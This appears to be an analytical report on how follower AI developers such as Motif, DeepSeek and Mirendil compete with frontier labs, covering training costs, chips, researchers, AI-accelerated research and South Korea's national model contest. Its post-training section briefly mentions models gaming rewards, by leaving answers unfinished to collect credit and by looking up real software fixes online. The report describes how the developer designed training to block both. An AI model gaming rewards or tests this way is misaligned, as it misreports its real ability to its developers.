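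These examples show what absorptive capacity means in practice. Motif's engineers could read about both methods for free, but to use them, they had to recognise from their own measurements that the methods weren't working properly and figure out why.

### Turning the base model into a product

Motif's pretrained model scored 68.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. That is about 12 points above the highest score that Zhang and colleagues estimated models with roughly the same pretraining compute could reach, even after post-training. The test settings may differ, but better data probably accounts for some of the gap. Motif's pretraining text included question-and-answer pairs and examples of following instructions, so pretraining covered some of what developers used to leave for post-training.

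Motif began post-training by fine-tuning a preliminary model and studying where it failed, especially on long tasks with tools. Motif then wrote examples aimed at those failures, discarded the preliminary model and fine-tuned the original base model on the full set of training examples. Many of these came from Nvidia's published post-training data, supplemented by synthetic examples. One collection the report cites was assembled for distillation and contains records of models solving programming tasks. Even when a developer pretrains its own base model, that model may therefore learn indirectly from other developers' models.

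Motif then made seven specialist copies of the fine-tuned model, covering areas such as mathematics, chat and office documents. It trained six with reinforcement learning and the seventh, for software engineering, on successful worked examples. It trained them separately because checking an answer takes much longer in some fields than in others, and a problem with one reward can disrupt training in the others.

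To combine the specialists, Motif had the general model write answers and asked the relevant specialist how probable it found each token:

signal for a token = log(specialist's probability) − log(general model's probability)

If the specialist gives a token a 60% probability and the general model gives it 20%, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. A negative signal makes it less likely. Motif could use the teachers' probabilities because it owned those models.

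Motif had to design the rewards carefully. It trained one specialist to admit when it didn't know something by giving it a third of a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. Blank or unfinished answers also earned nothing, since the model could otherwise have collected the third of a point by never finishing. For software engineering, Motif threw out examples in which a model had looked up the real fix online.

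The results are uneven. Motif took DeepSeek's scores from public leaderboards and tested its own model itself:

| Test | Motif 3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.9 | 64.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 30.1 | 42.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (avoiding false answers) | 71.6 | 5.9 |
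| CritPt (research-level physics) | 6.6 | 12.9 |

Motif used a tenth of DeepSeek's pretraining compute, but it matched or beat DeepSeek at using tools and was much better at not making things up, which its specialist models had been trained to do. It did worse on factual knowledge and half as well on research physics. This fits the earlier finding that post-training improves a model's skills more than its general knowledge.

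Kan and colleagues rank Motif 3 as the best open-weight model from outside China, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, though judges eliminated it from a Korean government contest. Nvidia used nearly seven times as much pretraining compute as Motif, and much of Motif's data came from Nvidia. Post-training may explain why Motif 3 still ranked higher. When Magic compared base models from Nvidia and DeepSeek, Nvidia's predicted text better on most subjects, and Magic suspected that weak post-training caused the finished Nemotron's poorer results.

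### Checking the $15 million

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a hobby project that pretrained a small model in 43 hours on eight rented B200s, after evenings of debugging on a desktop graphics card. The $998 works out to about $2.90 per chip-hour, and by the 6ND formula each chip averaged 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the same speed and price, Motif's pretraining would take about 226,000 chip-hours and cost around $660,000.

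That estimate is probably too low, since splitting a large mixture of experts over 96 machines is less efficient than running a small, simple network on one. Magic spent about $4 million on a run of 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At Magic's cost per operation, Motif's pretraining would cost about $2.4 million, or roughly 840,000 chip-hours at $2.90 each. On 768 chips, pretraining would take 12 days by the lower estimate and 45 days by the higher one.

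The final pretraining run therefore probably accounts for 4% to 16% of the $15 million. The full amount would pay to run all 768 chips for about nine months. That is plausible for trials, failed attempts, seven specialists and a good deal of reinforcement learning, so the estimate looks sound.

The sum is an estimate based on current rental prices, so Motif may have paid less or more. The company had raised $17 million, so paying the full sum would have left little for salaries. The report acknowledges support from South Korea's science ministry, whose contest gave teams subsidised computing and data, so public money probably covered part of the cost.

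### How much Moreh's experience explains

Motif built on earlier work at Moreh, the Korean company it spun out of in February 2025. Moreh makes software for running AI on large clusters, and two years before the spinout it had described training a 221-billion-parameter Korean language model on 1,200 AMD chips. Motif released its first model, with 2.6 billion parameters, four months after it was founded. It released a 12.7-billion-parameter model later in 2025, followed by Motif 3.

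Moreh's specialty matches some of the strongest parts of Motif's work. Motif's engineers rewrote parts of the standard training software, modified a widely used attention program to output the values they needed, and timed transfers out of chip memory so that they added no delay. A new team could have bought the same 768 chips and got much less training out of them. It might also have spent its first year on faults that people from Moreh had seen before.

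Clusters are only part of the explanation. Motif also got most of its data and post-training software from Nvidia, and its main design ideas from DeepSeek and others. Marin, a rough comparison, had no parent company to pass on cluster software. It took about two years to get from its beginnings at Stanford to its 535-billion-parameter run, training models with 8, 32 and 67 billion parameters along the way. Motif went from its founding to a 314-billion-parameter release in 17 months, even though Marin had well-known researchers and donated chips. Moreh's experience probably saved Motif months and several million dollars, but the quality of the finished model owes more to the data and post-training.

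Both teams worked their way up through smaller models. In latecomer terms, neither expected its first plant to be a good one.

### What open recipes now supply

A newcomer in late 2026 can download training code and model checkpoints as well as papers. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced an open training system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that aims to efficiently train mixture-of-experts models with up to around a trillion parameters. Motif has published example code for its own improvements. For practice on a small budget, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with training code and checkpoints from different stages of training. Hugging Face has written long playbooks that describe its mistakes, including the one it made with SmolLM3.

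A complete recipe can be enough to reproduce a model. Ai2 published the data, code, settings, checkpoints and logs for the 7-billion-parameter version of its Olmo 3 model. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran et al., 2026) describes how a Google team then retrained the model on Google's chips, using different software. The new model matched the original on text that neither had trained on.

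The team's engineers work on large-scale training professionally, and Ai2 took part. They also had the original logs, so they could compare their loss with Ai2's at every stage and knew that any difference meant an error. A developer training a new design can compare its loss only with a forecast from its own small runs. If the loss comes out 2% too high, the developer has to decide whether the forecast, the data, the software or a chip is at fault. Recipes have removed much of the work of building a first model, but they help less once a developer goes beyond what others have published, as it must to do better than last year's open models.

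### Ten times less compute

Magic says its recipe is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. It compared models by bits per byte, the average number of bits a model would need to encode each byte of unfamiliar text. Lower is better, and the measure allows fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. By Magic's estimate, its recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about $500,000 of compute, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek's model used. Magic's $4 million run scored 0.194 on private code, better than DeepSeek's 0.202.

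Because the scaling curve is so flat, these small differences in loss translate into large multiples of compute, and small errors in the curve can change those multiples substantially. Magic was trained in four runs, each with roughly ten times the compute of the one before, which scored 0.527, 0.463, 0.407 and 0.383 on recent research papers. The last tenfold increase improved the score less than half as much as the previous one. If that slowdown continues, Magic's advantage at larger scales will be smaller than its early runs suggest.

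A model can also predict text well without being good at useful work. Magic's mathematics test measures how well a model predicts solutions written by Kimi K3, which would favour any model trained on text in a similar style. Magic also gave its largest model a short round of reinforcement learning, after which it solved 72% of 400 private competition problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This result is encouraging, especially as DeepSeek presumably used far more reinforcement learning, but competition mathematics is among the easiest skills to train. The result is not evidence that the model can repair software for hours, and Magic deliberately gave less weight to subjects such as local news.

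Magic's first attempts at scaling up, after a small model in late 2024, "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The company spent a long time making training stable, then combined tens of improvements. Three earlier generations of its models used about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, four times as much as the run in the headline result. Magic has not published its training recipe, so a newcomer would have to go through much of the same process.

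AI agents may reduce the human labour needed to train a model from scratch. In October 2026 Mirendil, a start-up that wants to automate AI research, said that one researcher had trained a coding model with 100 to 500 billion parameters in three and a half months for less than $10 million. Industry experience had suggested that a model of this size needs at least dozens of people. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that agents wrote over 99% of the code without starting from an existing training framework, and that Mirendil used only public data and no distillation.

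The model is good but behind the frontier. On a test of predicting unfamiliar code, it had a loss of 0.222, while Kimi K3 had 0.193. In Magic's own runs, an improvement of about that size took over a hundred times more compute, though the two companies' tests may not be comparable. Like Magic's result, these losses measure prediction in a base model. 字母榜 doubts that the project has lowered the barrier to entry much.

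The division of labour supports that doubt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), agents ran the experiments while the researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust. Two of Mirendil's founders had worked on the Gemini models at Google DeepMind before moving to Anthropic, where one started that company's effort to automate AI research. Agents replaced most of the programmers on this project, but the company directing them already had people who knew what a healthy training run looks like. A stronger test would be whether a group with the same agents and budget could get the same result without anyone who had trained a large model before.

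## Keeping up with the leading developers

Motif and Mirendil each built a good model for about $15 million or less, but both models trailed the leaders when they came out. To catch up, a developer has to improve faster than the leaders, which are improving quickly themselves and spending more every year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the leaders' costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. A 2024 study they cite, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, estimated that the cost of chips and energy for a final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the successor to a $100 million run costs about $1.4 billion three years later. A developer that started with $100 million and doubled its budget every year would have only $800 million by then.

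### Experiments and the $5.6 million model

Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses for trials and failed runs rather than the final training run. Suppose a team has 100 ideas for improving its recipe. It tries each one on a model that takes a thousandth of the final run's compute, retests the best 20 at a hundredth, and then tries five combinations at a tenth. The three rounds use 10%, 20% and 50% of the final run's compute, or 80% in total, before counting crashes, data trials or post-training experiments. A team with a tenth of the compute has to test fewer ideas or test them on smaller models, where Magic found that many improvements are illusory.

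According to Epoch AI's April 2026 figures, Anthropic's computing budget in 2025 was over ten times the combined budgets of two followers, MiniMax and Z.AI, but smaller than OpenAI's. Both followers still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read published papers and study open models. This suggests that they cannot simply copy what works.

DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million is the price of one training run, which can be very different from the cost of a programme. It comes from the December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The claim is credible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an ordinary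 speed for this hardware.

The same report states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Many readers missed this, and the following month Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final run may account for a fifth or less of a programme's compute. On that basis, V3's computing cost at least $28 million. The V3 report also credits more than a hundred researchers and engineers. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at DeepSeek at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. At that rate, a year's wages for the team would add perhaps $15 million.

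Even that total treats the chips as rented by the hour, while DeepSeek needed a cluster that was available whenever it had something to test. In January 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent more than $500 million on chips. So $5.6 million is roughly what repeating the run would cost a developer that already had DeepSeek's staff, software and finished recipe.

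### Chips and power

China has plenty of electricity for data centres but not enough good chips to put in them. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to count the cooling units on the roofs and work out how much heat the buildings could shed. They estimated from that and from Huawei's chip sales that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together match 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The true figure could plausibly be from 36,000 to 141,000.

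Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has about fourteen times as much capacity.

Huawei's chips are spread over many places, so comparing two sites does not compare two countries. But Huawei's total production is also small. By the end of March 2026, it had sold 907,000 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or around three-fifths of Colossus 2. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI calculates that even smuggling in ten times as much of it as Huawei can get at home would raise the company's 2028 output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

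The comparison probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in training. On paper, one of Nvidia's B300 chips does about 3.3 times the work of a 910C. Cunningham estimates that it does eight to ten times as much in actual training, because training chips must constantly exchange updates, and delays and failures reduce what a large cluster delivers. If Colossus 2 runs mostly on Nvidia's newer chips, the estimate of Horinger's training capacity falls from 7% of Colossus 2's to between 2% and 3%.

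Slower chips do not prevent a large training run. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion total parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips without having to return to an earlier checkpoint. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible. Outside tests place LongCat near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

Lost time is the greater problem. Cunningham estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3's would take 50,000 of Huawei's newer 950DT chips about 49 days and the same number of Nvidia GB300s about five days. A developer can wait 49 days for a final run, but it can't easily wait that long to learn that an idea was bad while a rival tests ten. DeepSeek may already have lost time this way. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, using Huawei chips delayed the training of its next-generation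 model. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

A follower also has to grow fast just to keep its share of the world's AI computing capacity, which has increased about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. The site's capacity would grow by about three-quarters, while world capacity would more than quadruple if its present trend continued.

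### Researchers

Hiring experienced researchers can replace some experiments. Someone who has seen an idea fail on a large model can save a new employer from paying to test it. Developers rarely publish such failures, so hiring is the main way to learn about them.

The richest developers are also the best placed to hire. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Epoch AI suspects that pay helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Staff are a large expense even compared with chips. In Cottier's 2024 study, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost of four well-known models.

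Microsoft's experience tests whether written knowledge can replace people. The company has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and one of the world's largest stocks of chips. Yet MBI Deep Dives' *License to Chase the AI Frontier*, an investor newsletter published after Microsoft's 2026 results, finds it surprising that no Microsoft model is among the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking. The newsletter attributes this to caution, arguing that professional managers find it harder than founders to justify such a speculative expense. Until late 2025, Microsoft's contract also limited the size of the models it could train by itself. The case therefore shows that access to a leader's papers and code doesn't automatically produce a leading model, but it doesn't show how Microsoft would do if it tried as hard as Meta has.

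### Feedback from users

A developer with many users learns where its model fails by seeing which answers they accept, which code they delete and which requests they keep rephrasing. It can turn those failures into training tasks, train a new version, release it to some users and compare it with the old one.

Cursor has described how much this can help on a narrow task. In September 2025, it said its model for suggesting the next edit handled over 400 million requests a day and learned from whether programmers accepted each suggestion. Collecting the data for one round of training took about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

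Meta offers its coding model Muse Spark 1.2 almost free to users who let it keep their data. MBI Deep Dives takes this as a sign that such data is valuable, and now sees data as the most likely source of lasting advantage for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, publishing weights has a hidden drawback. When another company hosts Kimi K3, Moonshot gets wide adoption but does not see users' conversations.

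A developer needs more than users to keep up with the leaders. Few companies have more users than Google, but its models had fallen behind the best Chinese ones on the Artificial Analysis index by July 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). User feedback also helps most when success is easy to see. An accepted edit is a clear signal, but a user may thank the model for a wrong answer about tax law, and training on that feedback would reinforce the error.

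### Inventing and copying

Epoch AI asks whether a developer short of compute could make up for it by using what it has more efficiently. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If it halves the compute that everyone needs, a tenfold gap is still tenfold.

Epoch AI expects leaders to invent faster than followers, if anything. Testing inventions takes compute, and some of the best ones, including the network design behind nearly all language models, save more compute the larger the model is. Google and OpenAI, which both have large computing budgets, produced that design, the early scaling laws and the first reasoning models. Followers have some advantages, however. Scarcity encourages invention, as when DeepSeek developed its compressed form of attention and a reinforcement learning method that uses less compute, which others then adopted. A leader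 may also hesitate to risk an enormous run on an untested design.

Copying has a better record. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. Knowing that something is possible helps a follower choose which few experiments to run. But even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and the leader keeps working meanwhile. Leaders can copy too, especially from open-weight models, whose makers publish their designs.

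Epoch AI thinks followers probably can't make up the whole disadvantage, even with distillation. Its argument is about averages, so it doesn't rule out a follower making a major discovery by luck.

### Meta and xAI

If computing matters this much, a company with enough money for chips ought to reach the frontier. Meta has tested that more expensively than anyone. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models and previewed a third, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. That works out to at least 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about sixteen times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Meta's early scores for Behemoth were only slightly better than those of the version of V3 that DeepSeek had released two weeks earlier:

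| Test | Llama 4 Behemoth | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.7 | 68.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.4 | 49.2 |

Behemoth had not finished training, and the test settings may differ, but Meta never released it. One of the smaller models, Maverick, also embarrassed Meta. It came second on a popular ranking by human voters, until people noticed that Meta had entered a special chat version. The version anyone could download came 32nd.

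More chips wouldn't have fixed the problems that SemiAnalysis described in its July 2025 account of the failure. It said that Meta had changed how Behemoth assigned tokens to experts and switched to a new source of web text partway through the run, and had chosen a form of attention that handled long reasoning badly. It added that rival research groups each favoured their own methods and nobody settled the matter with proper tests.

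Meta then bought talent. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's founder in charge of a new laboratory staffed with researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere. A year later, Meta had joined the developers near the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and Woodward and Rogoyski count it among the companies whose own announcements suggest that their models can carry out cyberattacks without supervision. MBI Deep Dives still called a credible frontier model from Meta a "hypothetical scenario". Impressively, the money seems to have put Meta back among the followers within about a year, but not at the front.

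xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, is the best example for the other side. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups. In 2024 it had a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips running 122 days after starting work on it. Grok 4, released in July 2025, led several public tests. No other newcomer has gone from nothing to the front so quickly.

xAI found it harder to stay at the frontier than to reach it. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably got less out of their training compute than models of their size should. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models and above every model from xAI, Meta and Google, although Moonshot has far fewer chips than any of those companies. SpaceX's decision to pay $60 billion for Cursor also suggests it wanted something its data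 centres could not supply.

Both companies had enough chips, but xAI hired experienced people from the start, which may be why it succeeded sooner. The two cases suggest that enough computing power makes a developer competitive, and that its rank after that depends on how well it chooses and checks its experiments.

### Why followers have not fallen further behind

Followers have kept up better than one might expect given a tenfold disadvantage. Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines many tests, weighting each by its difficulty. On that index, open-weight models have trailed the frontier by a roughly constant number of months, even though the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

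A fixed ratio in resources produces a fixed delay if everyone advances at the same rate:

lag in years ≈ log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows 3.3-fold a year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months (a 2.8-fold gain a year), effective compute grows about ninefold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is about a year behind.

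The measured lag is shorter. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* places Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier, based on a preliminary estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index. By the same formula, a five-month lag corresponds to a compute gap of about two and a half times. Followers therefore seem to make up a factor of four of their tenfold disadvantage, or about three-fifths of it on a logarithmic scale, using only copying, distillation and good engineering. The calculation is rough because it uses growth in the world's chip stock as a proxy for growth in training runs, but it fits Epoch AI's guess that such methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of several.

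The lag varies with the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, K3 was only about a month and a half behind. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

All these figures also count from the day of release, but Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before it went to selected outside organisations. If July's trends continued, Moonshot would match it in late December, more than eight months after that limited release. Whether the gap is widening depends on which leader is used for comparison. Anthropic was gaining about 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.AI and 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. Tang Jie of Z.AI has said that the gap may be widening.

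### AI systems as researchers

The steady lag depends on leaders and followers improving at similar rates, which may not last if AI systems do more of the research. The leading companies now use such systems heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how its own coding agents are changing its work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that some of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than better agents.

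METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them on tasks that skilled people have also done. In its earlier results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated those results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success is hard to define. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

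A separate METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate is shaky, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

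Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each contributes equally and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

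research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, which rises to perhaps ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller effect. To keep the agents, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. By Cotra's formula, the agents are therefore worth a 20% to 30% increase in research output, not a doubling or tripling. The question was hypothetical and concerned a different company, but the two estimates are so far apart that the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

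### Renting know-how from a model

On a hopeful reading, a developer that is behind can now buy access to AI agents with skills it could not hire. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, which is where an inexperienced team is most likely to fail. They succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code to serve models, but a newcomer can use vLLM or SGLang for free.

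Rented labour could also make up for missing chips. Developers with few chips have the most to gain from using them efficiently, and in Cotra's formula, ten times the labour would fully offset a tenfold shortage of experiment compute. But that labour has to include deciding which experiments are worth running, which is harder to teach a model. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is difficult to apply to choosing a research direction because success is vague or slow to show.

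Some of this help comes from models that providers cannot withdraw. Kimi K3 matches Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of writing kernels, the low-level code that determines how fast experiments run on a chip. An operator that has downloaded K3 can keep using it to write kernels. The operator may not need the best model either, because the leading developers already know most of what a newcomer has to learn.

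### Better models for their makers

A leading developer can use the same agents, and usually better ones. Its staff work with new models before anyone else does, and it has far more chips to run them on. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are counted along with public ones. Epoch AI wrote in April that if AI speeds up research, the capability gap could widen even while the compute gap stays the same. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

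Renting is also expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is several times a junior salary at DeepSeek. A team of 30 working this way would spend $18 million a year, more than the estimated computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments. OpenAI pays only what its own chips cost to run, but a customer has to pay the list price, and the provider may refuse to sell to it.

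A better model also raises the value of the experiments a developer can already run. Cotra's formula multiplies labour by experiment compute, so if everyone's labour rises tenfold, a developer with ten times the chips keeps the same proportional lead while its absolute lead grows. A follower catches up only if its agents improve more than the leader's, which is possible when it starts with weaker staff but less likely once both rely mainly on agents.

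Anthropic acts as though other developers still lack something valuable. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers" (quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Any company would guard its methods, but guarding these would achieve little if a rival could already get them by asking a model.

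## How to tell whether an actor can build

Developers keep their methods secret, so outsiders usually see only a finished model and its test scores, which don't show who trained it. Harvey's Tenet beat frontier systems on legal work even though Moonshot had done nearly all the training. A ministry could download the same weights, rename them and present the model as its own. To judge whether an organisation can build a model, an assessor needs records from the training run.

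South Korea has tried to judge this in public. In June 2025 its science ministry launched a contest to build a national model, with five teams competing for government support. The target was at least 95% of the performance of leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The teams have since argued about almost every kind of evidence an assessor might use.

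### What to ask for

Training logs are a good place to start because they are small and easy to check. A model with random weights gives every token about the same probability, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or about 12.2 for 200,000 tokens. A copy of someone else's model starts far lower, often around 2, because it can already predict text.

The log should also fit the computing the developer had. Upstage, a Seoul start-up in the contest, pretrained its first entry on 19.7 trillion tokens, according to labindex's *Solar Open 100B*. The model has 12 billion active parameters, so C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

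6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (19.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that takes about 985,000 chip-hours, or about 460 chips for three months. Upstage says it trained for three months on chips from the government programme, which was lending each team 768 by the first half of 2026, so its account is plausible. But a dishonest developer can invent a log or copy one from another run.

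Intermediate checkpoints are much harder to fake because each one is a working model. The assessor can load several, measure their loss on fresh text and compare the results with the log. For a stricter check, the assessor can restart training from one checkpoint, repeat a few hundred steps on the recorded data and see whether the weights end up close to the developer's. Missing checkpoints prove little, since teams delete old ones to save space, and each takes up more than a terabyte for a model of this size. Checkpoints also don't show who did the work, because a foreign contractor could have run the whole job and left the files behind.

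An assessor can learn more about a team's skill from its failed training runs than from its successful ones. Hugging Face, for example, was able to explain how it noticed the faulty random numbers in SmolLM3's training and why it started again. An assessor can ask an engineer to pick one failure and describe the first sign of trouble, what the team tried, and how it knew the fix had worked. Someone who only followed a recipe will probably struggle with the last question. But a team with no failures may just have had a good recipe, and a long list of failures isn't evidence of skill if the same fault keeps coming back.

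Data records should show where the text came from, how the developer filtered it and in what order the model saw it. They can reveal a dependence on other models that is not visible in the weights. labindex reports that 4.5 trillion of Solar Open's training tokens, nearly a quarter of the total, were synthetic, written by Upstage's earlier Solar Pro 2 and by open-source models. Developers sometimes refuse to share such records because they fear copyright suits, so a refusal does not prove such a dependence.

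A second model is the best single piece of evidence, provided that it improves on the first for reasons other than a bigger budget, because such an improvement shows that the developer has learned something. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and a 10-trillion-token training mixture. One pass through that mixture would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about two-thirds of what the first model used. Upstage also found that the new data mixture beat the old one at an equal number of tokens.

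The phone company SK Telecom reported an even larger improvement. Its A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1, and its average score on 14 tests rose by 32.2 percentage points, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. They also report a gain of about 83.9 points on tests of long texts and agent tasks. That would be extraordinary on a 100-point scale, so it may be a relative increase. An assessor should ask for both sets of raw scores and rerun the tests on both models.

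A small gain can also understate an actor's ability to build. LG AI Research's co-head told 안 and 서 that the lab's progress might look gradual because the team had greatly enlarged its model, which it considered necessary for competing with the leaders. This explanation could be an excuse, or the larger model could be a sensible investment. The third model should show which.

Finally, the assessor should find out who made the decisions during the training run, including who was on call when the loss jumped, and whether they still work there. Famous names on an advisory board are weak evidence that an organisation can build. Experienced staff can also make a new organisation look more capable than it is, because its first success may depend on what they learned elsewhere.

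No single record is enough to show that an actor can build. A reasonable standard is to credit an actor with building capacity when it has trained two models, the logs and checkpoints of both stand up to scrutiny, and many of the same people worked on both. An assessor without access to internal records has to rely on the published weights, the technical reports and the sequence of releases, and should be less confident.

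### Korea's definition of an independent model

The ministry wanted a model that Korea could keep using and changing whatever foreign suppliers did. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports how it defined such a model. To meet the technical criteria, a team had to train the model from scratch, with its own design, data and learning process, though it could use open-source tools. The model also had to be free of outside licensing restrictions, and the team had to follow open-source licences and disclose what it had used.

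In January 2026 the ministry excluded Naver Cloud, part of the company behind Korea's largest search engine, under this definition. Naver's model could handle images and sound as well as text by using encoders, which turn a picture or a recording into numbers a language model can process. Digital Today traces the vision encoder to Alibaba's Qwen models. Naver had passed the benchmark tests, and the encoder's licence allowed Naver to use it.

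Vice minister Ryu Je-myung objected that Naver had used the encoders' weights unchanged. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), Ryu said a team could start from open-source work but had to clear the weights and retrain with its own data. Naver answered that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was minor, but the ministry didn't consider this answer because it came after the evaluation had begun. Naver accepted the decision.

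Critics thought the ministry was testing the wrong thing. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the right to modify and operate a model matters more than whether every part was built from scratch. That is a good argument for a government worried about losing access, since nobody can withdraw encoder weights that Naver already holds under a permissive licence. The argument is weaker if the government also wants people who could build the next encoder.

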